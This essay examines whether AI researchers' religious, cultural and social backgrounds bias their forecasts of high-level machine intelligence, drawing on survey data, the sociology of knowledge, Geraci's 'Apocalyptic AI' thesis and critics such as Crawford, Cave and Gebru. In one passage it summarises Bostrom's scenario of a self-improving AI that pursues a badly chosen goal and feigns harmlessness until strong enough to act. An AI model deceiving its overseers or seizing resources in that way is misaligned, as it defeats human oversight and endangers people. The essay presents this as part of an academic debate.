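# Do AI researchers' backgrounds bias their forecasts, and does bias make a forecast false?

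## What is in dispute: a claim about the future and the person who makes it

In May and June 2016, a team from Oxford, Yale and the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before and asked when machines would outperform humans at everything. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Researchers with a first degree from Asia predicted a 50% chance of this happening within 30 years, while those with a first degree from North America predicted a 50% chance within 74 years.

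Both groups work in the same field, publish in the same places and can read the same papers. If they had the same evidence, then something other than evidence influenced at least one group's forecast, and perhaps both, but we can't tell which from the 44-year gap. One group could still be nearly right for bad reasons. The gap is a reason to trust the experts' average less, but it doesn't show whether 30 or 74 years is closer to the truth.

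Sociologists, scholars of religion and other critics argue that AI researchers' forecasts reflect their religion, class, profession, funding and circle of friends. Others reply that the origin of a claim has no bearing on its truth. A forecast here is a claim that something will happen by a certain date or with a stated probability. Much of the dispute concerns one event, the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which a 2016 survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a more demanding standard than that of an earlier survey, which asked only for a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

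### What a critic may conclude

To make an argument from a forecaster's background, a critic has to say whether it implies that the forecast is false, that the reasons given for it are weak, or that the forecaster's word deserves less weight. Critics often don't say which they mean.

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd published an article arguing for a significant chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, by 2030. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that many readers accused him of believing the hype from AI company chiefs. Suppose the readers were right about where he got his view.

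A forecaster's bias wouldn't show that the forecast was false. An umbrella seller has a motive to predict rain, but the prediction may still be right. To show that general AI will not arrive by 2030, a critic needs facts about AI rather than about the enthusiasm of chief executives.

Todd's core claim was that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: larger training runs, training by trial and reward, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. Suspicion of hype might help a critic decide where to look, since enthusiasts tend to pass over obstacles, but the critic would still have to find an obstacle to show that Todd's reasons were weak.

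The charge matters most to a reader who could not judge the argument and was going along with it because Todd seemed well informed. If he was only repeating what company chiefs had told everybody, his agreement with them was not independent support, and the reader should give it less weight. How much less is hard to say, but discounting a forecast should move the reader back toward the view they would have held without it, which need not be the opposite view. When Todd returned to the article in October 2026, he judged that it had underestimated the pace of progress. That bears on his numbers but does not settle where he got them.

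The 2016 survey is a starker case because respondents gave their HLMI forecasts as a few points on a probability curve, without arguments a critic could fault. A critic would again need evidence about AI to show that 30 years or 74 years is false. The remaining dispute is over how much to trust the respondents' judgment.

### Background and bias

Background means a forecaster's culture, religion, education, profession, employer, income and intellectual circle, but not the evidence they hold. Bias is a systematic push on a judgement, in one direction, that does not come from the evidence. Critics often treat the two as the same, but a background can also give a forecaster evidence. Someone who works at an AI company may see models months before the public does. If that person expects faster progress than an outsider, the difference could come from bias or better information, and the two forecasts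 alone aren't enough to determine which.

Researchers may also have been optimistic about AI before they took the job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, credits surveys of AI researchers with reaching people who know the technical work directly, but warns that they may include too many optimists. People who think a field has great prospects are more likely to join it. If researchers joined for that reason, a critic who blames the job for their optimism has confused cause and effect.

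The word "background" also covers several kinds of influence that work differently. Cultural influence is what a person absorbs from a country, a religion or a school system. Grace and colleagues approximated this by using the place of a respondent's first degree as a stand-in for country of origin, and noted that many of their Asian respondents had since moved to study or work outside Asia. Professional influence comes from training and career. A researcher who has spent twenty years on a method has reasons other than money to expect it to succeed. Financial influence comes from salary, shares, grants and the hope of raising more money. Community influence comes from the colleagues, friends and online forums whose approval a person values. In a close circle, people can repeat one estimate until it looks as if many of them reached it independently.

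These influences are hard to separate because real people are subject to all of them at once, but each would produce a different pattern in the forecasts. Money might explain a gap between company staff and university staff, but it could hardly explain one between graduates of two continents who now work for the same employers on the same terms.

### Why forecasts are more exposed than laboratory results

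Suppose a laboratory announces that its program translates better than a rival's. A team with different beliefs and funders can run both programs on the same sentences. If they get the same result, readers can accept it without knowing anything about the people who first announced it.

A forecast for 2046 cannot be checked yet, and even the passing of the date may not help much. The Asian group's forecast amounted to an even chance of HLMI by 2046, and the North American group's to an even chance by 2090. If HLMI arrives in 2060, that will be consistent with both forecasts, because a single outcome rarely refutes a probability. Testing whether people's probabilities are reliable requires many forecasts by the same people, which is one reason Grace and colleagues also asked about nearer milestones, many of which their respondents expected within ten years.

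AI researchers are experts in building learning systems, which is a different skill from predicting the course of a technology. Grace and colleagues asked why anyone should think that AI experts can foresee progress in AI. They cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But they also gave two reasons for optimism. Long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, so experts have trends to extend. And the average of many people's predictions tends to beat the prediction of one person picked at random.

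Both points have some force, though averaging helps less here than it seems to. It cancels only errors that point in different directions, and the critics allege a bias that the whole group shares.

Most people see a forecast as a number, without the reasoning. In October 2026 a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reported that in the latest round of the same series of surveys, the even-odds date for HLMI had moved earlier, to 2042. The article explained that the survey's figures for catastrophic risk were expert estimates, not calculations from measured frequencies. Still, an ordinary reader can do little with "2042" except believe it or not. Who the experts are makes up a large part of that reader's evidence, so a critic who raises doubts about the experts raises doubts about most of what the reader has to go on.

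### How an idea arose and how people justify it

Philosophers of science usually keep a claim apart from the person who makes it by separating the "context of discovery", the thinking by which somebody arrived at an idea, from the "context of justification", the defence of that idea as correct. The terms go back to Hans Reichenbach, writing in 1938, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes that his own version was more complicated than the one that became famous. In the famous version, psychologists and sociologists study how a hypothesis began, which may have been in a dream or a grudge, but whether it is any good depends on the tests.

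Scholars have argued ever since about where to draw the line. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, reports the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene's suggestion that the useful core of Reichenbach's distinction is the difference between describing and evaluating. That version fits the 2016 survey well. Explaining why graduates of Asian universities answered 30 years is a descriptive task that a sociologist could take on, while deciding whether anyone should believe that answer requires an evaluation.

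But separating a claim's merit from its origin protects some claims better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton held that a sound method of inquiry both led to a result and proved it, so how someone arrived at a claim mattered a great deal to its standing. The idea that a claim's merit does not depend on its origin became widely accepted in the 19th century, as scientists came to judge hypotheses by testing their consequences. A forecast of HLMI has few consequences that anyone can test today, and when a respondent gives only a number, its only support is the judgement that produced it. The question of why anyone should accept a forecast of 30 years is then nearly the same as the question of how the forecaster arrived at it.

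### Mannheim and Bloor

Sociologists who study how ideas arise have mostly been more careful than their reputation suggests to distinguish a claim from the person who makes it. Karl Mannheim, whose *Ideology and Utopia* appeared in 1929, did much to found the sociology of knowledge, the study of how social position shapes what people think. Marxists had used "ideology" for the distorted thinking of other people. Mannheim applied it to everyone, including Marx and himself, as Mayo explains in *Karl Mannheim's Contributions to the Development of the Sociology of Knowledge*.

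Mannheim's own example was a peasant's son who moves to the city and comes to see the village ways of thinking he once took for granted as the outlook of one place among several. This doesn't show him that the villagers are wrong. Mannheim held that a view rooted in a social position "might merely represent a partial view", and that tracing it to that position helps to show how far it holds. He called this relationism, to distinguish it from the kind of relativism that rejects all standards. Kettler and Meja state in *Karl Mannheim and the Sociology of Knowledge* that, for Mannheim, knowing the social origin of an idea cannot by itself settle whether the idea is valid. Critics objected that if social position limits all thinking about society, it limits Mannheim's theory too, and that he was exempting himself from his own rule.

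Mannheim exempted the exact sciences. As Faragó (2002) recounts in *Relativism in the Sociology of Knowledge*, the statement that two and two make four does not show who first made it, or where or when. A forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) looks much more like the historical and political thinking that Mannheim wanted to examine than like arithmetic. Computer scientists make such forecasts, but these concern what machines will cost compared with human workers, and the date HLMI arrives depends on investment, politics and the habits of institutions as well as on algorithms.

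In the 1970s, David Bloor of the University of Edinburgh extended the sociology of knowledge to the natural sciences and even to mathematics with his "strong programme". Its best-known rule, symmetry, is that the same kinds of cause should explain true beliefs and false ones. Sociologists who follow this rule may not attribute an error to politics or religion and then treat the correct theory as needing no explanation.

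Critics took symmetry to mean that all beliefs are equally good, or that evidence plays no part in science. Bloor rejected both readings. In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), he said that symmetry means being equally curious about true and false beliefs, and that it assumes the two differ. The original statement of the programme, quoted in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, already allowed that causes other than social ones "will cooperate in bringing about belief".

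Under this rule, a critic who explains the survey's 30-year answer by something in Asian culture must explain the 74-year answer in a similar way, and cannot treat the North American figure as simply what the evidence supports. Likewise, a critic who traces confident AI forecasts to religion or money cannot put sceptics' doubts down to good sense. On Bloor's view, both true and false beliefs have social causes, so finding the social cause of a forecast cannot, on its own, show that the forecast is false.

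### The positions and the facts that divide them

Some scholars of religion argue that AI forecasts repeat an old religious pattern, in which a corrupt world is about to give way to a perfect one. Other critics trace the forecasts to the forecasters' social position, above all their class, employers and funders. Defenders of the forecasts answer that showing where a claim came from cannot refute it, and that trying to do so commits the genetic fallacy. A middle view accepts this but adds that a claim's origin can still be a reason to be less confident in it.

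Philosophy alone won't settle the dispute, because it depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether researchers' backgrounds affect their forecasts after accounting for differences in evidence and in who chooses to enter the field. The second is whether the affected forecasts turn out less accurate than the others. If background shifts the predicted dates without making them less accurate, critics will have explained something about the researchers but given no reason to discount their forecasts.

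## The argument that AI forecasts repeat religious ideas

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular science writing in which machines soon surpass people and people escape death by moving their minds into machines. He argues that this writing applies the plot of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts to robotics. His main examples are Hans Moravec, a pioneer of mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea of the Singularity, a moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence. Moravec expected this within a few decades, and Kurzweil predicted it for 2045.

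### Geraci's three parallels

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Geraci identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation in the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He returned to the comparison with AI forecasts in a book, also titled *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), and in an article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which cites particular pages of Moravec and Kurzweil for each element.

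Ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation and 4 Ezra describe a world in which good people suffer, evil prospers and sin taints everyone. Moravec and Kurzweil think the problem is biology, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think before they die. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death.

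The old religious texts predict that God will soon defeat evil and set up a kingdom free of it, while the AI forecasts predict that intelligent machines will spread through the cosmos and turn unthinking matter into thought. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) estimated that a person and their immediate surroundings would take up about 10¹⁸ bits, so a city of a million people would need 10²⁴. He calculated that the solar system could hold 10³⁰ such cities if every hundred atoms stored one bit.

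In the religious account, the faithful receive glorified, angelic bodies for their life in the kingdom. Moravec describes replacing a failing brain with electronics, piece by piece, until none of the original is left, while the person's thoughts and awareness continue. Kurzweil adds that a virtual body will be good enough in a virtual world. Both think a person is a pattern and not a particular body, so an accurate enough copy is as good as the original. This also lets them promise that simulation will bring back the dead.

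Moravec and Kurzweil both expect evolution to bring this about without God. Moravec extended Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips, and Kurzweil treated Moore's law as one case of a wider "Law of Accelerating Returns". According to Geraci, evolution plays the role that providence played for the ancient writers, making the ending both certain and good. Kurzweil himself connects evolution with God in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), writing that it "moves inexorably toward our conception of God" but never reaches it. The blog post *ray kurzweil is evidence for* (2014) reproduces the passage.

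The match between AI forecasts and religious ideas is closer in some passages than in others. Replying to the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil again called evolution a movement in a spiritual direction, but he also said that no particular story of the 21st century was inevitable, only the exponential pace. That leaves the ending more open than Revelation does. In Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace*, people who move into machines do badly. Moravec compares them to someone in a deep diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins, and expects them to shed their human traits to compete. The dead live again only when some vastly greater mind happens to think about them, and it may alter the story. All three of Geraci's elements are present, but the future Moravec describes is much less appealing than heaven.

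### Did religion cause the likeness?

Geraci argues that belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds not only resembles the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture but results from them. He admits that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity, but thinks we can see in hindsight how the desire for it grew out of that tradition.

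The historian David Noble had already made a broader claim of this kind in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that the Western enthusiasm for technology continues a thousand-year-old religious tradition, which began with the beliefs that the apocalypse was near and that increasing knowledge would help to recover what humanity lost in Eden. According to *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, a blog essay that quotes him, Noble meant this "literally and historically". His book covers AI, in a chapter called "The Immortal Mind", as well as space exploration and genetic engineering. A Publishers Weekly review of the book quotes his remark that AI's advocates "wax eloquent" about immortality and resurrection by machine.

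Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, thought Noble had the order of events backwards. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"*, he pointed out that the horse collar, the spread of windmills and new glassmaking methods all came before Joachim of Fiore, the medieval prophet with whom Noble's story of religious motives really begins. Barnes thought people wanted better tools anyway and justified them in Christian terms because their culture was Christian, partly to avoid suspicion of worldliness or magic. He also complained that Noble quoted religious engineers and astronauts without indicating how many of their colleagues shared their views.

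Barnes's explanation could apply to Moravec and Kurzweil too, and Geraci supplies some evidence for it. He observes that almost all the Apocalyptic AI authors reject the God of Judaism and Christianity, and that they use themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority. If so, the themes may have affected only how they presented their forecasts. Moravec could have reached his forecast by plotting computer power on a graph and then described it in language that his readers already found moving. A critic who wants to show that religion shaped the forecast itself has to rule that out.

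Geraci's best evidence that religion shapes ideas about AI, and not just the language used to express them, is a comparison with Japan. In Shinto, *kami*, or sacred power, can be present in trees, rocks and things people make. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate the emperor's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some visitors prayed to it. Minoru Asada, an engineering professor at Osaka, attributes Japanese people's ease with robots to a belief that everything has a soul. Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature within them. Geraci warns against reading too much into this, because in Buddhism everything has the buddha-nature, and Mori denies that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious.

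On this account, a robot in Japan can join a sacred order that already exists, so nobody needs a break in history or an escape of minds from bodies. The comparison is suggestive, but the support for it is thin. Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, most of the evidence is anecdotal, and Geraci himself says that the work on Japan needs considerably more data. The comparison also concerns how warmly people receive robots, not when they expect them to match humans. If apocalyptic religion made people expect transformative machines soon, Western researchers might give earlier dates, but in the 2016 survey graduates of Asian universities did. That counts only slightly against Geraci, since Asia includes many countries besides Japan and where people studied doesn't establish their religion.

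Geraci's argument covers a handful of authors and their readers. He says that most Western robotics research does not depend on the promises in these authors' books, and when he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, he found that many people there had never discussed them. In his survey of robot hobbyists, 30% had read at least one such book.

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity. Most of the contributors agreed with Kurzweil that the brain is a computer and that a machine could in principle equal it, but nearly all of them thought this was centuries away at the earliest. They had grown up in much the same religious culture as Kurzweil and Moravec, so that culture alone can't explain why the two men expected it within decades. Standing apart from the apocalyptic books doesn't seem to have made the doubters better forecasters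 either. Machine-learning researchers most recently gave HLMI even odds of arriving by 2042, which is far closer to Kurzweil's timetable than to the doubters'.

### What Geraci concludes about the forecasts

Geraci mostly uses the comparison to discuss the forecasts' influence, not to show that they are wrong. He says that the theology in popular AI books matters for the funding of robotics and for public debate "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". He notes that Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in December 2003, and he credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with a doubling of federal spending on the field. He also cites Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found on a NASA site in California with money from Google, and which had more than 1,200 applicants for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.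 If religious hopes are helping to steer public money, the public should know and be able to argue about it, whether or not Kurzweil's forecasts are right.

Geraci went further in a 2018 essay for CenSAMM, a British centre for the study of apocalyptic movements. He wrote that the connections between robotic and religious prophecy "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies. He reasoned that no apocalyptic vision has ever come true, so there is little reason to believe the latest one.

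But he qualified this almost at once, writing that Moravec and Kurzweil point to measurable progress in hardware and software, which on the face of it is more promising than relying on a dream one had in the night. His next objections had nothing to do with religion. He argued that extrapolation can't allow for surprises, that growth runs into economic limits and shortages of materials, and that exponential growth can't continue for ever. Those objections would be no stronger or weaker if Moravec had never written anything that sounded like scripture.

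Geraci also judged that Moravec's vision looked little closer in 2018 than it had in the 1980s, citing the software that Kurzweil's team at Google was building to suggest short replies to emails. That judgment is now only partly right, because although nobody has uploaded a mind, AI systems in 2026 write much of the software at the companies that build them. In a more recent article in the journal *Zygon*, Geraci asks what the study of religion could contribute if technological progress produced artificial general intelligence. He treats that outcome as possible but uncertain, so he evidently does not think the religious parallel settles whether it will happen.

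### Likeness and the record of failure

To judge whether AI forecasts are credible, and not only whether they resemble religious ideas, a critic can compare three groups of people who predict catastrophe. Some evangelical Christians predict from the Bible that the world will end soon, and such predictions have always failed. Climate scientists also predict disasters, but their methods have a good record. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming, and ten gave figures consistent with the warming that followed.

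The critic adds that AI researchers have a history of disappointment. James Lighthill's 1973 report on British AI research found that most people in the field felt let down by its first 25 years. In 1981 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, which received $850 million from the government and ended with disappointing results in 1992. AI researchers also warn of a sudden break in history, as evangelicals do, so the critic concludes that the two groups' predictions belong together and that climate change should be a higher priority than AI.

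This argument has two premises, that the forecasts resemble religion and that the forecasters have a poor record. The record seems to account for nearly all of the argument's force. Most people would take AI researchers' warnings seriously if the researchers had been right about every milestone for fifty years, even if the warnings resembled the Book of Revelation, and would discount them if the researchers had been wrong for fifty years, even if the warnings sounded nothing like religion.

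A plot like that of a prophecy is a poor guide to which past forecasts a forecast of AI catastrophe should be compared with. Prophets have a dismal record, while technology forecasters have a mixed one, and some recent technology forecasts, including Benjamin Todd's by his own account, proved too cautious. People look at past forecasts to learn how reliable a method is, and reading scripture is a very different method from measuring computer power. Geraci's concession about measurable progress supports this distinction.

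The prophets' record is also less informative than it looks when the prediction is human extinction. No one would survive to look back on a correct prediction, so anyone who checks the record will find only failures. This doesn't make the prophets any more reliable, but we can learn little from their unbroken run of failures about how likely extinction is.

Climate science is a further difficulty for the critic, because environmentalists have their own apocalyptic streak and forecasts of fire, flood and drought also contain biblical echoes. The critic can reply, perhaps rightly, that the echoes in AI writing are more specific, such as virtual heavens and a single all-powerful being that remakes the world. But climate scientists earn trust because their models were right about the warming, and they would deserve the same trust however many biblical echoes their reports contained.

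### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Critics have lately made frequent use of religious language, though not always for the same purpose. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacks what he calls the religion of technological salvation. His targets, according to Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, include Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos as well as Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that the book opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for the future, which include perfect health and immortality. Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* reports that Becker also considers the billionaires' vision implausible and morally fraught. Calling the vision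 a religion might explain why people find it attractive, but the claim that it is implausible needs separate support.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna write in *The AI Con* (2025) that some optimists "deify AI" and that stories of extinction make it seem godlike. Their point is mostly about salesmanship, since a technology that could end the world sounds like a good investment. Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, develops the religious parallel in *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, published by Religion News Service. He observes that talk of the end times reassures some believers because they take it as evidence of God's power now and see themselves as on God's side. He thinks talk of AI doom can similarly comfort people who build AI. If he is right, even a frightening forecast may reflect wishful thinking.

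In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) draws the most direct conclusion from the similarities between AI forecasts and apocalyptic prophecies, which is that policymakers need not worry much about the warnings. The warnings interest him mainly for the ancient fears they reveal. He finds six stages in most prophecies of a violent passage to a better world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. He then matches AI to each stage. For example, the trials are mass unemployment and social upheaval, the threat is a superintelligence that doesn't share human values, and the rescuers are the few technologists who can put it right.

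A sound warning could fit the pattern too. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, their announcement would be a prophecy, panic and hardship would follow, humanity's survival would be in doubt, and everyone would hope that a few experts could save them. A government that ignored the astronomers because the story was familiar would make a terrible mistake.

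Thelot also combines the views of different people in his six stages. The corrupt present and the utopia come mainly from optimists such as Kurzweil, while the threat comes from people who want the optimists to stop. Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, separates a hopeful form of millenarianism, which expects a golden age, from a pessimistic form, which expects the eradication of the human race. Some people hold both views at once, and Yudkowsky seems to be one of them. But many researchers who worry about AI have no interest in living for ever, so fewer of Thelot's stages apply to them.

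### Replies to the religious comparison

The most common reply is that resemblances to religion are easy to find. In *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a religious commenter listed ten features that transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, shares with the Abrahamic faiths, including an elect who see the truth, a God in the form of a friendly AI, resurrection through freezing the dead, sacred symbols, and a scripture in the form of Yudkowsky's collected posts. Another commenter answered that a definition of religion broad enough to include transhumanism would also include organised sports. When the discussion turned to whether Confucianism counts as a religion, the religious commenter conceded that transhumanism in general does not.

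Others in the thread admitted that some believers in the Singularity behaved like members of a cult. One of them distinguished the sanity of the groups from the plausibility of the idea, and a critic would need to show that the first affects the second. Another joked that if the Singularity is a religion, it is the only one "with a plausible mechanism of action".

Transhumanists tend to concede that their outlook can offer direction and purpose, as religion does, and that long life and godlike intelligence used to be religious concerns. But they say they differ in expecting to get these things in this world, through science and engineering, and in wanting to find out where they are wrong. They also have another explanation for the likeness. In an epic from about 2000 BC, well over a thousand years before the first Jewish apocalypses, the Sumerian king Gilgamesh looks for a herb of immortality.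 If people everywhere have wanted to escape death, Revelation and *Mind Children* may be alike because both respond to that wish, and not because one influenced the other. Geraci could fairly respond that a universal wish doesn't explain why the Western answer takes the form of an imminent and total transformation, when the Japanese material he describes does not.

The warnings of disaster have a defence that the promises of paradise lack, because they describe a mechanism, which is a better thing for critics to examine than the plot. As Thelot recounts his argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that a machine at human level could improve itself faster and faster. If it had a badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, it might use up everything on Earth to pursue it, and it might pretend to be harmless until it was strong enough to act. Someone who knows nothing about Bostrom's upbringing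 can attack any of these steps, for instance by arguing that self-improvement would slow down. The story of the beast in Revelation has no comparable steps to dispute. A chain of plausible steps can still be as wrong as a vision.

Religion might affect a forecast most directly through its date. Apocalyptic writers expect the end soon, usually within their readers' lifetimes, and one LessWrong commenter suspected that 2045 was popular because it was far enough away to sound plausible and near enough for most people to expect to see it. Another commenter recalled that Kurzweil had arrived at the date by projecting the growth of computing until machines were doing about a billion times as much computation as all human brains together. Wishful thinking could have influenced his choice of threshold, since there is no obvious reason to choose a billion. But Kurzweil was born in 1948 and will be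 97 in 2045, and a lower threshold would have given an earlier date that he was much more likely to live to see.

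## The argument that AI forecasts reflect the social position of those who make them

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, offered an explanation for why so many prominent people in technology had begun to fear superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any human. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in The New York Times, she wrote that the loudest voices in the debate were "affluent white men" and suggested that for them the biggest threat was perhaps "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator". She argued that people who already faced discrimination had nearer threats to worry about.

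Crawford focused on the forecasters' place in society rather than their religious inheritance. Other critics have since connected that place with the forecasts in several ways. Some think powerful people imagine machines treating them as they have treated others. Others trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) back to eugenics, point to the money that dramatic forecasts attract, or describe a small community whose members recruit and fund one another. A critic can hold all of these views, but they rest on different evidence, so some may be right even if others are wrong.

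### Projection

Crawford called the warnings about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her evidence concerned those problems, such as bias in the software that courts, employers and police forces use. It is good evidence that software can discriminate, but she did not try to show that the warnings were false, and someone can accept her evidence and still worry about superintelligence.

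*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports survey experiments that tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from more immediate harms. The experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but it didn't make them less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is fairly direct evidence about ordinary readers, but foundations and legislators may be different, because money or time they give to one problem can't go to another.

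Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, put Crawford's remark in historical context. Aristotle argued that people who lack reason are slaves by nature. The idea mattered less in Christian Europe, where kings claimed their thrones by divine or inherited right. It returned when Europeans wanted to justify conquering other peoples. In 1869 Francis Galton, who later coined the word "eugenics", set out to show that mental ability is hereditary and determines success in life. During the First World War American psychologists gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank races in a 1923 book, though he later admitted that his analysis of racial difference was baseless. He also created the first SAT, the American college entrance test.

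Cave infers that a culture which has long believed that superior intelligence justifies ruling others will expect a more intelligent machine to rule it. Educated white men have the most to lose, because the same belief has justified their position. If the machines arrive, these men must give up either the position or the belief. Cave suggests that people outside the elite "might be less concerned", since people who claim to be superior already oppress them.

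Cave acknowledges that he is assuming a link between this history and what people believe about AI today. His guess about people outside the elite is the easiest part to check, and the American figures I know best do not support it.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), asked 2,000 adults whether they supported developing AI. Of those with household incomes above $100,000, 59% did, compared with 33% of those with incomes below $30,000, and men were more supportive than women. People can oppose AI without fearing superintelligence, and poorer respondents may have been thinking about their jobs. Still, affluent people do not appear to be the more fearful group. Affluent white men have also been among the most vocal in dismissing the danger, which a theory based on their social position does not explain.

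Cave and Dihal, in *The Whiteness of AI*, looked for the same fear in pictures. In April 2020 they ran image searches for "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence robot", using a browser that hid their location and search history. The humanlike figures in the results were overwhelmingly white. Films follow the same pattern, from *Metropolis* to *Ex Machina*. Cave and Dihal argue that white designers and directors unthinkingly making white machines is not enough to explain this, because the same industries often give extraterrestrials the features of other races. Ming the Merciless, the tyrant in *Flash Gordon*, is a caricature of an East Asian. They argue instead that white audiences can imagine losing only to a superior version of themselves.

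This is reasonable evidence about how people portray AI, but it has less bearing on forecasts, because a researcher who gives even odds of HLMI by 2042 may not be picturing a robot. Cave and Dihal suggest that the images could distort ideas about who is at risk, for instance by drawing attention to lawyers' jobs and away from the poor, and they say their interpretations need further investigation. A hostile reply, Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021), objects that the essence of AI is "the automation of mathematics and logic". This misses their point about portrayals, but it fairly implies that what the software will be able to do doesn't depend on how films portray it.

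The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that the warnings about AI reflect the technologists who make them. Elon Musk had described an AI, built to pick strawberries, that covers the whole surface of the Earth with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) observed that this AI grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, as every technology start-up wishes it could. He thought that technologists who had always worked this way could not conceive of a powerful agent that knew when to stop.

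Chiang rejected the suspicion that the warnings were a ruse to draw attention away from what the companies were doing. He argued that if it were true, Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was "actually pretty complacent about AI". Chiang thought the fears were "probably genuine" but denied that this made the threat real. He came closer than Crawford or Cave to calling a forecast wrong, but one of his reasons was technical. He argued that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, were not useful for tasks in the physical world.

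Steven Pinker, a psychologist who is generally optimistic about technology, thinks that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He says natural selection gave some primates a desire to dominate, which an intelligent machine need not share.

People who give the warnings can answer that the danger they describe requires no such taste. Musk's machine takes over the land because strawberries grow on land, and someone who knew nothing about venture capital could work that out. The resemblance to companies may even support the warning. Chiang wrote that we already live among machines with no insight into their own behaviour, and that we call them corporations. If firms run by people can pursue a narrow goal long after it has begun to do harm, that is some reason to think software might too. Chiang's stronger objection is that forecasters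 dismiss the question of why anyone would give a machine so much control.

### TESCREAL and the descent from eugenics

Cave observes in his history only that the word "intelligence" carries a lot of baggage. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and trace an intellectual lineage. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they ask why so many people in AI treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal. They coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics, according to the introduction to Truthdig's live event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*.

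TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four look forward to enhanced human beings, superhuman machines and the spread of new kinds of minds through space. Rationalism here means the community Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists hold that how our actions affect the distant future is among the most important considerations in ethics.

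Gebru and Torres cite history to support the lineage they propose. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Ben Goertzel, who helped to make "artificial general intelligence" a common term, also wrote a manifesto for cosmism. In their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres conclude that the framework behind much of the pursuit of AGI "is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", and that discriminatory attitudes have carried over from that tradition.

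They also make an engineering argument. A system with a specific use, such as reading X-rays, can go through standard tests because engineers know what it is supposed to do. Nobody can test an undefined system that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can show that it is safe. This seems stronger than their other argument against building AGI, and it does not depend on the genealogy. Neither argument is about when AGI will arrive, so someone could accept the whole genealogy, agree that building AGI is dangerous and discriminatory, and still expect it to succeed by 2030.

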